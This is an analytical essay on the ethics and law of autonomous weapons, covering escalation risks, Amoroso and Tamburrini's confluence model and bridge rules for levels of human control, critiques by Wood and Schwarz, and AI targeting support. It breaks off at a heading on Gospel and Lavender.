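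Real incidents are consistent with this. Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone, in June 2019, when relations were already very tense. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes the absence of a wider war to the drone having nobody on board. In 2025 NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their territory, but when three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* describes both cases and Lin-Greenberg's conclusion that drones lead leaders to use force in more situations, but that the clashes often stay small.

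Whether replacing crewed aircraft with drones makes war more or less likely depends on how many incidents occur and how likely each one is to lead to war. Suppose rivals shoot down ten crewed aircraft over some period, and each incident has a 5% chance of leading to war. The expected number of wars is then 0.5. If drones cut the chance to 1% but triple the number of incidents to 30, the expected number falls to 0.3. With 60 incidents, it rises to 0.6, which is higher than with crewed aircraft. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

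The wargames also concern the loss of a drone, not an attack by one. If an autonomous drone kills a dozen border guards, their government has lost people, and the player's remark about service members fully applies. Lin-Greenberg treats the effect of greater autonomy as an open question.

Critics of the ban object that drones already keep pilots safe, so autonomy adds nothing new. Amoroso replied in 2017 that remote control had kept drones from large-scale use in aggressive wars, because they needed a constant radio link and a lot of satellite capacity, and an enemy could jam them. Jamming has been a problem in Ukraine, as he expected, but both armies have still found ways to use remotely controlled drones in enormous numbers, so autonomy probably extends an existing trend.

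Many small conflicts can also do a lot of harm without becoming a big war. Lindsay (2023) links military automation to chronic limited conflicts, in which human suffering goes largely unnoticed. This may describe the danger better than a sudden rush to war does, though the harm is also harder to attribute to any one weapon.

### Two objections from just war theory

In *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, which came from research funded by Britain's Ministry of Defence, Blanchard and Taddeo (2022) say the whole argument about more frequent wars is poorly supported. They argue that the harm from even one war is hard to predict. Predicting a weapon's effect on all future wars would require knowing how the length and severity of each war affect the next, and there is no general rule for this. New weapons also change what counts as war, so the number of wars before and after their introduction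 may not be comparable. The clashes over drones support this point, because shooting down an uncrewed aircraft is not obviously the same kind of event as invading a country.

Their other objection concerns the principle of last resort, which requires leaders to try other reasonable means before they fight. A leader who goes to war too early because robots made it easier has acted unjustly, but Blanchard and Taddeo blame the leader, not the weapon. They are right about blame, but this does not help much in choosing between two rules, because lawmakers should also ask what people will do under each. Murder is wrong whatever the weapon, but a government may still want to know whether selling guns more freely would lead to more murders. Blanchard and Taddeo claim only that the principles for judging when war is just are unsuited to assessing the weapons, not that the feared wars will never happen.

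They also recall NATO's 1999 bombing of Kosovo, where pilots flew high to stay safe. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that this shifted too much of the risk onto civilians, and critics of the war also said it was not a last resort. The case fits Tamburrini's fears fairly well, although the aircraft that concerned Walzer all had crews.

### Repressive regimes and armed groups

Soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot their own people. When the leaders of the Soviet coup of August 1991 wanted the parliament building in Moscow stormed, elite troops balked and the coup collapsed. Human Rights Watch, which Amoroso and Tamburrini cite, warned that a ruler with autonomous weapons would not have this worry. Such a ruler would still need engineers and mechanics, who could also refuse, but far fewer of them than soldiers.

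The history of repression weakens the argument. Rulers have usually found soldiers willing to fire, as China's did in 1989, and remotely controlled drones already let a few loyal operators do the work of many. Autonomy would matter most to a regime with too few loyal people to staff even the control rooms.

Armed groups, by contrast, would first have to get hold of the weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini conceded in 2017 that a special control regime, under a treaty or a Security Council resolution, might keep the weapons out of the wrong hands without a general ban. That is harder to believe now, because the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia ran on a cheap commercial computer, and governments can hardly control exports of a part with so many civilian uses. A ban would face the same difficulty, and it would not bind terrorists. Its main benefit would be to reduce the number of finished weapons that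 a group could steal, buy or copy.

### Machines that react to each other

Suppose two patrol drones from hostile states are flying over the same stretch of sea, each programmed to return fire. If one mistakes a flash of sunlight for a launch and shoots, the other will shoot back and each will call in more drones. Within a minute, dozens could be fighting without any person on either side having decided anything. Neither army could have tested for this beforehand, because each keeps its software secret from the other. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that a hacker might start such a fight on purpose, and that machines left to patrol a region after a war could keep it a battlefield for years.

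The closest recorded parallel comes from finance. In May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading helped to drive the fall. The comparison supports the mechanism but also suggests a remedy. Exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, and armies could program similar pauses. A commander may be reluctant to do so if the enemy's machines will keep firing, so rivals have good reason to agree on such limits.

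Lin-Greenberg's wargames are reassuring as long as only machines are lost, because people would have time to stop fighting before anyone died. The danger is much greater if drones also fire on crewed ships, or if one side mistakes the fight for the start of a larger attack.

### Weaker nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence between two rivals depends on both being able to strike back after a surprise attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini fear that large swarms of autonomous weapons, flying at several times the speed of sound, could destroy so much of a nuclear arsenal that its owner could no longer retaliate. The state with the swarm would then be tempted to strike first. Its rival, knowing this, would have a reason to launch early in a crisis rather than risk losing its missiles.

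Present drones are far from able to do this. Most are slow and carry too little explosive to break open a missile silo. Aircraft on the ground are easier targets. In June 2025, Ukraine hid small drones in lorries deep inside Russia and used them to destroy or damage some of the bombers that can carry Russian nuclear weapons. People steered those drones remotely, so the attack did not depend on autonomy. It also did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, which rests mostly on missiles in silos, on mobile launchers and in submarines. An attacker who destroyed 95 of 100 missiles would still face five, and few governments would accept that risk.

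Tamburrini's 2023 paper describes a less direct route to nuclear war. If autonomous weapons gave one side a large advantage in conventional fighting, its opponent might threaten to use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. NATO planned in roughly this way during much of the Cold War because it expected to be outnumbered on the ground. The precedent makes this risk credible, but any other source of conventional superiority would create it too.

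Some of the five mechanisms are much more plausible than others. An arms race is visible, and there is reasonably good evidence that low risk makes force more attractive. An unintended war between machines and a disarming strike by swarms remain conjectures, although they would do by far the most damage.

### Two rules for combining duties and results

These arguments are hard to combine with those about dignity and responsibility. Arguments from duties are about killing people, so they do not apply when one robot attacks another. Wide consequentialism covers that case, but it could justify using a robot sentry that killed people, if the sentry was accurate and did not undermine anyone's security. A campaigner who used both kinds of argument could end up condemning the sentry and also permitting it.

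Amoroso and Tamburrini's solution, which they call a confluence model, gives each kind of argument its own territory:

- **Priority rule.** Wherever arguments from duties against autonomous weapons apply, no expected benefit can override them.
- **Default rule.** Where they do not apply, wide consequences decide.

| Use | Do the duties apply? | Does it threaten stability? | Result under the model |
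|---|---|---|---|
| Border sentry that kills without human control | Yes | No | Prohibited, even if it saves lives |
| Iron Dome shooting down rockets | No | No | Permitted |
| Swarm attacking unstaffed nuclear facilities | No | Yes | Prohibited |
| Unmanned vessel trailing missile submarines | No | Yes | Prohibited |

The model leads to a wider ban than either kind of argument would alone. The ban also covers destabilising weapons under human control, because a swarm is no less threatening to the other side's missiles when a person controls it.

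Amoroso and Tamburrini defend the priority rule on legal as well as philosophical grounds. International law recognises some norms, known as *jus cogens*, that admit no exception and that states cannot set aside even by treaty, such as the bans on slavery and genocide. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the basic principles of humanitarian law, human rights law and international criminal law have the same status. The objections about unlawful killing, responsibility and dignity draw on those principles, so as a matter of law they should take priority over appeals to good results, regardless of the philosophical debate about consequentialism.

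Amoroso and Tamburrini base the default rule on the UN Charter, whose first stated purpose is to maintain international peace and security, and on a 1984 General Assembly declaration that states should direct their policies towards eliminating the threat of war. One legal scholar had objected that the law on starting wars applies regardless of which weapons a state uses. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree about any particular attack but reply that the law of peace and security also covers policies that make attacks more likely. This is a sensible reading of the Charter's aims, but it falls well short of showing that the Charter prohibits a weapon. If a threat to stability were enough to make a weapon unlawful, many nuclear missiles would have been illegal for decades.

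### The vessel behind the submarine

Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are the nuclear forces most likely to survive a surprise attack, because an enemy does not know where they are. Amoroso and Tamburrini imagine an unmanned vessel that follows one of these submarines for weeks. Radio signals travel badly through salt water, so the vessel would have to steer itself. Following a submarine harms nobody, so the priority rule does not apply. But if every submarine were followed, an attacker could hope to sink them all at once, and their owner could no longer count on striking back. The default rule therefore supports prohibiting such vessels.

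Following a submarine is much easier than searching for one. A submarine that leaves port at 5 knots can be anywhere within about 220 km a day later, an area larger than England. A vessel can avoid that search by waiting outside the port or at a narrow strait and following the submarine from there. In his 2023 paper, Tamburrini mentions two American craft that might do this. Sea Hunter is a surface vessel for autonomous missions of up to three months, and Orca is a very large underwater drone built by Boeing. Sea Hunter was originally meant to track quiet diesel-electric submarines, but the missile submarines of the major nuclear powers run on nuclear reactors.

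The public evidence that missile submarines are becoming detectable consists mostly of forecasts. A British Pugwash report of November 2016 predicted that unmanned vessels were likely to undermine the stealth of existing submarines within a decade. About ten years later, no government has announced that it can track all of a rival's missile submarines, though a government that could do so would have good reason to keep it secret. A 2020 report from the Australian National University forecast that the oceans were at least likely to become transparent by the 2050s. The United States and Britain are building new missile submarines that they expect to use for decades. Their navies know more than outsiders do, so this is some evidence that they expect the submarines to stay hidden, but governments are also slow to abandon expensive programmes.

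Trailing submarines is not new either. In 1969 the American submarine USS *Lapon* followed a Soviet missile submarine for weeks, and deterrence survived. One reason is that an attacker must find every submarine at sea. If a state has four on patrol and an enemy has an even chance of following each, the chance of following all four is only 1 in 16. If the chance for each is 90%, it rises to about two in three. Britain normally keeps only one missile submarine on patrol, so an enemy with a 90% chance of following that submarine would have the same chance of following the whole force at sea. Cheap unmanned vessels would therefore threaten small nuclear powers long before they threatened large ones.

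The paper does not discuss a flaw in this example. The vessel only follows and reports, so it does not meet the US definition that the paper adopts. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover it unless the drafters also included unarmed surveillance craft. The vessel is dangerous because of the information it provides, and a fleet of crewed ships that provided the same information would be equally dangerous, though much more expensive.

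### Does the model hold up?

The claim about legal rank is the least secure part of the priority rule. Amoroso and Tamburrini call it a relatively unproblematic assumption and do not argue for it in detail. The UN's International Law Commission has since given it some support by including the basic rules of humanitarian law in its 2022 list of examples of norms that allow no exceptions. But that list begins with the ban on aggression. If the duty not to start wars has the same rank as the duty not to attack civilians, there is no general legal reason to put objections about how people are killed ahead of objections about unlawful wars.

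The list also omits a right not to be killed by a machine and a guarantee that someone can stand trial for every unlawful death. The priority rule depends heavily on these two ideas, because the authors accept that the objection about compliance may disappear as machines improve. Amoroso himself wrote in 2017 that the principles of humanity in the Martens clause are not a formal source of law and can only reinforce other arguments. An argument from those principles therefore seems unlikely to defeat every appeal to saving lives.

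The priority rule has its most uncomfortable result when it conflicts with saving lives. In the earlier invented example, soldiers would make 40 unlawful attacks and an unsupervised machine would make 20. If jamming rules out human control of the machine, soldiers are still the better choice under the priority rule. But the victims of the 20 extra attacks have rights too, and commanders owe them the duty of precaution. Duties therefore conflict with each other as well as with results, and the model has no rule for resolving a conflict between duties.

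An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute defends a total ban against a similar objection, that the weapons might cut casualties by 10%. The essay argues that most unlawful deaths come from military strategy rather than rogue soldiers, so armies could save more people by changing their strategy. This may well be true, and it is a good reason to change strategy, but it doesn't justify rejecting the weapons, since an army could change its strategy and use them too.

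It is also difficult to decide where the duties apply. A Harpy aims at a radar but may kill the people operating it, and debris from an intercepted rocket can fall on a street. If the priority rule applied to any risk to life, it would forbid Iron Dome, which the authors want to permit. Limiting the rule to deliberate attacks on people would leave out many of the deaths that worry critics most.

The default rule has a different weakness, which is that it depends on forecasts. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that the dangers of permitting autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits, but they do not estimate either. Suppose the weapons would save 10,000 lives over ten years, and a nuclear war would kill 100 million people. The expected deaths would equal the lives saved if the weapons raised the chance of such a war over those years by 1 in 10,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, and a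 supporter could claim with as little evidence that the weapons lower the chance by the same amount. This uncertainty justifies caution about weapons that could plausibly threaten nuclear forces, but it is a much weaker reason to ban an autonomous drone that attacks empty supply trucks.

The authors partly accept this, granting that not every use is destabilising and that a comprehensive ban might be excessive. States could instead prohibit aggressive and destabilising uses while exempting defensive systems and sentries. Zając, who opposes a universal ban, finds duty-based arguments dubious but thinks security concerns at least show a need for regulation. The two sides are closer on weapons that kill nobody directly than their positions on a ban suggest.

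Narrower rules could also be easier to check. For example, states might agree to keep unmanned vessels a certain distance from the ports where missile submarines are based. The locations of these ports are already known, so the rule would not reveal patrol routes. The port's owner could watch for intruders on the surface without inspecting anyone's software, though underwater vessels would be harder to detect. The rule would also apply whether or not the intruder counted as a weapon.

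## Tamburrini and Amoroso's rules for how much human control each weapon needs

Most governments that have spoken about autonomous weapons say that people should stay in control of them, but they disagree about what this requires. The usual phrase is "meaningful human control", which means real, not just formal, control over the use of force. Article 36, a British disarmament group, made the idea central to the debate in 2013, when it called for such control over every individual attack.

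Amoroso and Tamburrini give three reasons why the phrase "meaningful human control" spread. People can understand it without knowing how the machines work. It let diplomats discuss what people ought to do instead of arguing over where automation ends and autonomy begins. And it was vague enough for governments with opposed views to accept. Amoroso and Tamburrini noted in 2019 that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had agreed by 2018 that people must stay involved to some extent. But the United States preferred to speak of "appropriate levels of human judgment", and China complained that such phrases were too general. China's complaint was fair, because a phrase that both Russia and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots can endorse does not yet rule anything out.

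Nathan Wood, a philosopher in Hamburg, reports in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Ethics and Information Technology, 2026) that the experts in Geneva now write "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead. The new phrase leaves the same question open. Wood thinks the wording probably changed because some states found the old phrase too political.

Roff and Moyes (2021) made an early attempt to answer this question in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing first written for the Geneva talks of April 2016. They start from the premises that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. They argue that control is stronger when the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent;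 the user understands the aim, the weapon and the surroundings; there is a chance to act in time; and someone answers for the result. The list is sensible, but it has no thresholds. Roff and Moyes even allow another machine to make the timely intervention, and say that "timely" could mean picoseconds, far too fast for a person.

### Three roles for people

In their 2021 paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini make the phrase more precise by returning to three objections to autonomous weapons: that they will break the laws of war, leave nobody responsible and violate human dignity. They derive a role for people from each objection. As "fail-safe actors", people must stop the machine's failures from killing civilians. As "accountability attractors", they must know and decide enough for a court to hold them responsible if an attack is a crime. As "moral agency enactors", they must make the decisions that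 affect people's lives, bodies and property, because a machine is not a moral agent.

People must fill all three roles in every use of a weapon. This is demanding because they can fill one role without filling another. For example, a commander who thinks carefully before launching a Harpy can answer for the launch but cannot catch a mistake the weapon makes six hours later.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also set conditions on the quality of control. Operators need training in how the weapon fails, information that a person can understand, and an explanation of why the machine proposes a target. In their 2019 version, they said that weapons without such explanations are incompatible with meaningful control, and admitted that deep neural networks mostly cannot provide them. Taken literally, this would rule out many modern target-recognition systems even if a person approved every shot. The 2021 paper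 keeps the requirement but does not repeat the warning.

All three roles come from duties. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider the wider effects on peace less relevant to what control should involve, but they argue that human control would still help keep the peace because it slows most attacks to a pace people can follow.

### How a bridge rule works

A single formula for all weapons would be too loose for some and too strict for others. The two authors instead propose "bridge rules", which are if-then statements that connect the three roles to particular weapons. The "if" part describes three things:

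- **Task.** Does the weapon attack or only defend? Did people locate the targets beforehand, or does the weapon look for targets of opportunity? Are there people at the target?
- **Place.** How predictable are the surroundings, and might civilians, friendly troops or hostile machines be there?
- **Way of working.** Does the weapon loiter, rely on learned behaviour or operate in a swarm? All three make it harder to predict.

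The "then" part of each rule gives the level of human control required, from L1, where a person selects and attacks every target, to L5, where nobody is involved after activation. In one of their examples, if a weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are orderly enough, then it requires L4, where a person must supervise it and be able to override its choices.

Three yes-or-no questions under each heading would produce 512 combinations, and states will never negotiate 512 rules, so the default is very important. Where no rule exists, Amoroso and Tamburrini say that L1 or L2 should apply, which means a person must choose each target, with no more help than a list of targets proposed by a program. They would allow less human control for a particular weapon and use only by international agreement. They call this approach prudential because nobody can fully predict how the weapons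 will behave. It also requires any state that wants less control to make the case for it.

They offer negotiators five guidelines:

- L4 may be acceptable, but only for weapons that purely defend and attack only objects.
- L3, where a person approves each target, may be enough if people chose the targets during planning, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed.
- L3 may also be enough for attacks on people, or on vehicles and buildings with people inside, in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert.
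- Loitering, learned behaviour and swarming are reasons to require L1 or L2.
- L5 is unacceptable, unless the limits on area and time are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the targets.

These guidelines can conflict. A loitering weapon that hunts staffed radars in an empty desert qualifies for L3 because of its location, but its loitering is a reason for L1 or L2. Tamburrini and Amoroso do not say which guideline should take priority. This is reasonable in a proposal for negotiators, but two governments could apply the guidelines in good faith and reach different levels.

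### Five weapons under the rules

Amoroso and Tamburrini had already assigned levels to several weapons in 2017. The 2021 rules are stricter for most of them:

| Weapon | Level at which it works | Minimum control in 2017 | Minimum control in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Dome | L4 on paper, close to L5 in practice | L5 | L4 |
| Super aEgis II border sentry | L3 or L5, depending on the mode | L3 | L3 |
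| Harpy NG | L5 | L4 | L1 or L2 |
| Brimstone, searching a set area | L5 | L4 | L1 or L2 |
| Drone without a link, target already chosen | L1 | Not discussed | L1, so it may finish |
| Drone without a link, still searching | L5 | Not discussed | L1 or L2, so it may not attack |

The 2021 levels below L2 apply only if states have agreed to an exception. The entries for the two drones extend Tamburrini and Amoroso's reasoning to a case they do not discuss.

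**Iron Dome** calculates where an incoming rocket will land and fires an interceptor only if the rocket threatens the protected area. It is a defensive system that targets objects, and officers choose the protected area in advance, so the rules assign it L4. Nobody has to make a moral decision about a rocket, so human control has to fill only the other two roles.

**The border sentry** aims at people, so L4 is not available. It gets L3 because civilians should not be in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, and because the person who approves a shot can check whether the figure on the screen is wounded or surrendering. There is usually time to wait for that person's decision. The result depends on the location. In 2017 Amoroso and Tamburrini also assigned L3 to a Turkish gun tower for the Syrian border, but refugees cross that border, so under the 2021 rules the tower should fall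 back to L1 or L2. The difference between L2 and L3 may be small in practice, because when only one person is in view, choosing from a list of possible targets is much the same as approving a single target.

**The Harpy NG** is used to attack, and it loiters for hours looking for targets of opportunity, sometimes perhaps where civilians are present. These properties all point to L1 or L2, but the weapon allows neither. To follow the rules, an army would need a version with a camera and a radio link, such as the related Harop, which lets an operator pick the target.

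**Brimstone** is harder to classify. Some missiles lock on to targets that a person has already picked, and Amoroso and Tamburrini count these as L1. They also count a salvo fired at a specific line of tanks as L1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because a person has identified the whole group. But when Brimstone searches a box on the map for armoured vehicles, the operator believes there are targets inside but has not identified them. They call this a borderline case and refuse to list it as an exception.

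They note that an earlier Brimstone could work only in this autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a modification, and the new version lets a person mark the target with a laser. Even a military user, then, thought this kind of autonomy unsuitable for a campaign in a country full of civilian vehicles. It might still be acceptable in a tank battle in open country, where there could be far fewer of them.

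**A drone that loses its link** may finish the attack if its operator had already chosen the target, just as a missile may after it locks on. If the operator had not chosen a target, the drone would be working at L5 and should return or destroy itself. The case is harder if the drone loses sight of its tank behind some trees and finds a similar one 200 metres further on, because attacking the second tank would mean the software had selected a new target. A workable rule would therefore have to forbid the software from switching targets after the link fails.

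Under these rules, armies in Ukraine could keep using last-mile guidance, which accounts for most of the autonomy there, but not drones such as the V2U that search for targets without contact with an operator.

### The veto over Iron Dome

The rules have a weakness at L4, their most permissive level. L4 requires a person who can override the machine, but in 2017 Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote that Iron Dome's operators have a fraction of a second to do so. They concluded that the system is autonomous in practice.

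Simple arithmetic supports them. An operator who needs three seconds to check each track would take a minute to check 20 rockets arriving together, but the shortest-range rockets land in about 15 seconds.

The 2017 paper defined L4 as giving the operator a limited "but still manageable" time to veto. A footnote said "manageable" was meant to exclude Iron Dome and similar systems, whose vetoes were "utterly illusory". The paper allowed Iron Dome to operate at L5 instead, provided that officers set the area after considering the law. In 2021, the definition of L4 no longer included "manageable", L5 was unacceptable, and Iron Dome was a standard example of L4, although the operator's reaction time had not changed.

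The best defence of the 2021 version is that an operator can supervise an Iron Dome battery without judging each interception, and switch it off if it starts firing at the wrong things. That is real control, but the operator can step in only after the first mistake, which can be fatal. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, also deployed to stop missiles, shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. In their 2019 paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the Patriot cases as a tragic example of automation bias.

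In a footnote to the same 2019 paper, Tamburrini and Amoroso concede that some defensive reactions are too fast for people. They suggest a special regime for these, with displays that use colour to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile. This seems better than a veto that nobody can use. A treaty could permit L5 for interceptors that attack only objects, within a fixed area and with aircraft kept away, and require a person who can shut the system down. Tamburrini and Amoroso would then have to give up the claim that L5 is always incompatible with human control, which they have already qualified for cases with very tight limits.

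The problem is sharper for protective systems on vehicles, which shoot at incoming rockets and missiles, sometimes in a crowded street, too quickly for a person to choose the target. In 2017 Tamburrini and Amoroso wanted such systems switched to at least L4 in cluttered surroundings. In practice, a tank crew under fire would have to switch the protection off or pretend to supervise it.

### Is control before launch enough?

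The Dutch government's simpler answer, known as the "wider loop", is that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack, and nobody has to supervise the weapon afterwards. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) reports Mark Roorda's similar argument that NATO's existing targeting procedures can preserve control. *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, published by the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, would also count the decisions of the weapon's designers and of the planner who included it in the campaign.

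Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that planning may be enough for a target that people know exists and can locate with reasonable certainty, such as a bridge. It helps little with targets of opportunity. The state owes civilians care throughout the attack, and nobody can fulfil that duty if nobody can influence the weapon. In the earlier case of the radar that moved beside a school, even perfect planning at nine in the morning would not have prevented the children's deaths at one.

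At the other extreme, the lawyer Thompson Chengeta holds that a person must make each decision to kill, and the legal judgement behind it, in real time. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that rules this strict could ban defensive systems that nobody has challenged. Wood goes further and calls the demand for direct control over individual attacks a "ban in disguise". He argues that it would put even ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads at risk of a ban, since nobody directs each warhead.

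Wood also gives the most detailed defence of control before launch. A drone with one grenade cannot bring down a tower block, and a drone with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Commanders can also limit the area and time of an attack, require several sensors to agree, and load a list of markings that the weapon must not attack. His main example is a tank-hunting weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A careful commander would keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still deployed. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, the commander took a known risk, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing.

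He is right that limits of this kind are a form of control. The comparison with a grenade works less well, because a grenade explodes within seconds of the soldier's last look. If civilians had a 3% chance (an invented figure) of entering an empty search area in any given hour, the chance would be about 0.5% over ten minutes and 24% over the nine hours that a Harpy NG can fly. Wood accepts that precautions must grow with time and distance, and Amoroso and Tamburrini accept L5 within very tight limits. Both sides could therefore probably agree about the ten-minute flight, and perhaps about the nine-hour one.

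Wood would still disagree with Amoroso and Tamburrini about the flights in between, because they want control for different purposes. Wood asks whether the attack is an extension of the commander's will, and good limits can make it so. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want someone who can stop an attack that is going wrong, which limits set in advance cannot do. How useful that person is depends on how many errors people catch in practice, and neither paper gives figures for that.

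Wood also assumes throughout that commanders act in good faith. That is fair in an argument about whether control is possible, but a treaty has to work for careless commanders too. A rule that requires them to choose sensible limits is much easier to interpret loosely than one that requires a person to approve the target.

### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021 the Red Cross proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable by design. It would permit the rest, but states would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armies may use the weapons. A person would also have to supervise them and be able to step in.

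The Red Cross proposal resembles the bridge rules in treating attacks on people more strictly than attacks on objects. The two differ mainly in how they treat a weapon that no rule mentions. If a company invented an autonomous drone that attacked only empty supply trucks and behaved predictably, the Red Cross proposal would let an army use it at L4 within the general limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require L1 or L2 until states agreed otherwise. They prefer this because it leaves governments less room to exploit gaps in the rules.

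The Red Cross's rule seems better for the supply-truck drone, because the drone threatens few people and a general limit on where it flies would deal with most of the danger. The strict default makes more sense for unforeseen weapons that work in new ways, since general limits may miss what makes them dangerous.

Tamburrini and Amoroso read the Red Cross as demanding L1 or L2 for every attack on a person, which would be stricter than their own rule for the Korean sentry. That reading is doubtful because the Red Cross's prohibition covers autonomous weapons, and by its definition a sentry that needs a person's approval for every shot is not autonomous.

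### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft, approach control through the theory of free will. According to John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory they adapt, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to people and machines acting together, and set two conditions for meaningful human control:

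- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of people and to the relevant facts. If these had been different, it would have behaved differently.
- **Tracing.** What the system does can always be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understands it.

They illustrate tracking with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A system can therefore give correct answers without responding to the right features.

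The radar case shows that the tracking and tracing conditions can have different results. The weapon attacked the radar beside the school just as it would have attacked it on the hill. It did not track the most important fact, that the radar was next to a school, and this is why the children died. Tracing may well succeed, because the commander knew that the weapon could detect only radar, and investigators would therefore know to question the commander.

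The five levels don't show whether an operator contributes to tracking. The corporal in the earlier example, who had only a radar signal to go on, formally provided L3 but added nothing to tracking, because the approval would have been the same with or without a school. Any army that adopted the bridge rules would do well to test its operators by changing the scene and seeing whether their answers change.

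The theory is less helpful about who must be involved, because the reasons a weapon must track can be those of designers or lawmakers as well as operators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that autonomous weapons could meet the tracking condition, but a weapon that reliably recognised schools, surrender and everything else that matters might one day meet it with nobody watching. It would then be under meaningful human control at L5, which the 2021 rules exclude.

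Wood objects that control does not require tracking. A thermostat will not warm the office because a sick colleague is about to visit, yet its owner controls it. A man who fires blindly into the air controls his rifle, though he uses it recklessly. These examples fit the ordinary use of "control", but "meaningful" control was supposed to require more. The man has no idea where his bullets will land, and the people they could hit have good reason to care about that.

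### Could anyone enforce a strict default?

Tamburrini and Amoroso want states to announce and justify every exception they seek, and to share information that builds trust. In their 2019 paper, they also take up a proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann that armies keep a record of each engagement and show it to a treaty organisation when there is good evidence of an illegal autonomous attack.

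Such records would help after an attack, though an army could forge them and would be reluctant to reveal how its weapons work. They would be of little use before one, because a state could obey the rules in peacetime and then change a setting when jamming made L2 inconvenient.

The paper does not address a further problem with how exceptions are granted. Amoroso and Tamburrini say that states must agree by consensus that a lower level of human control is sufficient. Any one party could therefore block the exception for Iron Dome, and the default would then require a person to choose each rocket to intercept. Israel would be foolish to join on those terms, and the United States would have the same worry about Phalanx. Negotiators could solve this by writing exceptions for existing defensive systems into the treaty itself. Later exceptions would still be hard to get, which is presumably what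 Amoroso and Tamburrini intend.

National rules are easier to adopt than international ones, but they are also easier to abandon. The Pentagon's 2012 directive came close to the bridge rules, since it allowed supervised weapons to defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks but not to select people as targets. But Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that it also let senior officials override this policy. Under a strict international default, such a decision would be a breach that other states could protest, even if they could not prevent it.

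### Schwarz's doubt about the human in control

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, questions in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* whether people can have morally adequate control over weapons that use AI, even with a person in the chain. She rejects the common view that technology is a neutral tool. The system determines what operators see, how long they have and which options they consider, so it shapes the judgement that is supposed to control it. She expects the limits on human thought, knowledge and time to grow as the systems become faster and more complex.

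Schwarz's examples include ATLAS, an American programme for ground vehicles that aims to find and engage targets three times faster than a crew can by hand. The software marks "objects of interest" and a person chooses among them. This is L2 control, so ATLAS could satisfy Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict default. If Schwarz is right, a person can have one of the two highest levels of control and still mostly follow the software's suggestions.

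Wood, who defends autonomous weapons, has a similar worry. He thinks people who rely on a program's recommendations may stop using their own judgement, whereas a commander who sets limits for an autonomous weapon must first think through the whole attack. He overstates the contrast, since a busy commander can copy yesterday's limits without thinking. Still, two critics with opposite views of the weapons have found the same weakness in the default, which treats choosing from a program's list as nearly equal to finding the target oneself.

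Human control may still be possible, since officers sometimes disbelieve maps and radar screens, which also shape what they see. Armies can measure how far operators defer to a program by planting false targets in its list and counting how many the operators reject. L2 is real control if tired operators under time pressure reject most of them. If they reject almost none, the army needs to slow the system down or return to L1.

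## Human control over AI that recommends targets

Decision-support systems fall outside most proposals for regulating autonomous weapons, since a person still has to approve each attack. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that this person may approve every strike and still control nothing. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

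1. A person controls an attack only if they are able to notice that a recommendation is wrong and reject it.
2. This takes time, information and the freedom to say no.
3. Armies use the software to find targets faster, and then expect people to approve targets faster too.
4. People under this pressure accept most of what the machine proposes.
5. Their approval is then a formality, and the duties that require real control over autonomous weapons remain unmet.

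This most threatens the role of catching the machine's failures, one of the three roles that Tamburrini and Amoroso gave to people in 2021. The fourth step is a claim about how people behave, so it needs evidence from psychology and actual wars.

The time to make a decision can be short for two reasons. A nuclear missile typically lands within half an hour of launch, so leaders who receive a warning have little time whatever software they use. The paper calls this scarcity inherent. It calls scarcity induced when commanders press their staff to keep pace with a machine.

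In a hypothetical example, ten analysts each work ten hours a day, and each target takes nine hours to find and one hour to check, so they produce ten targets a day. Software that finds targets instantly frees 90 of their hours. With the same software, their commander can keep to ten targets a day and allow ten hours to check each one, ask for 100 and still allow one hour, or ask for 1,000 and allow only six minutes.

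The time available for a decision varies. A rocket launcher may drive away minutes after it fires, and an enemy who decides quickly pressures others to do the same. But many targets stay in place for weeks.

### Gospel and Lavender

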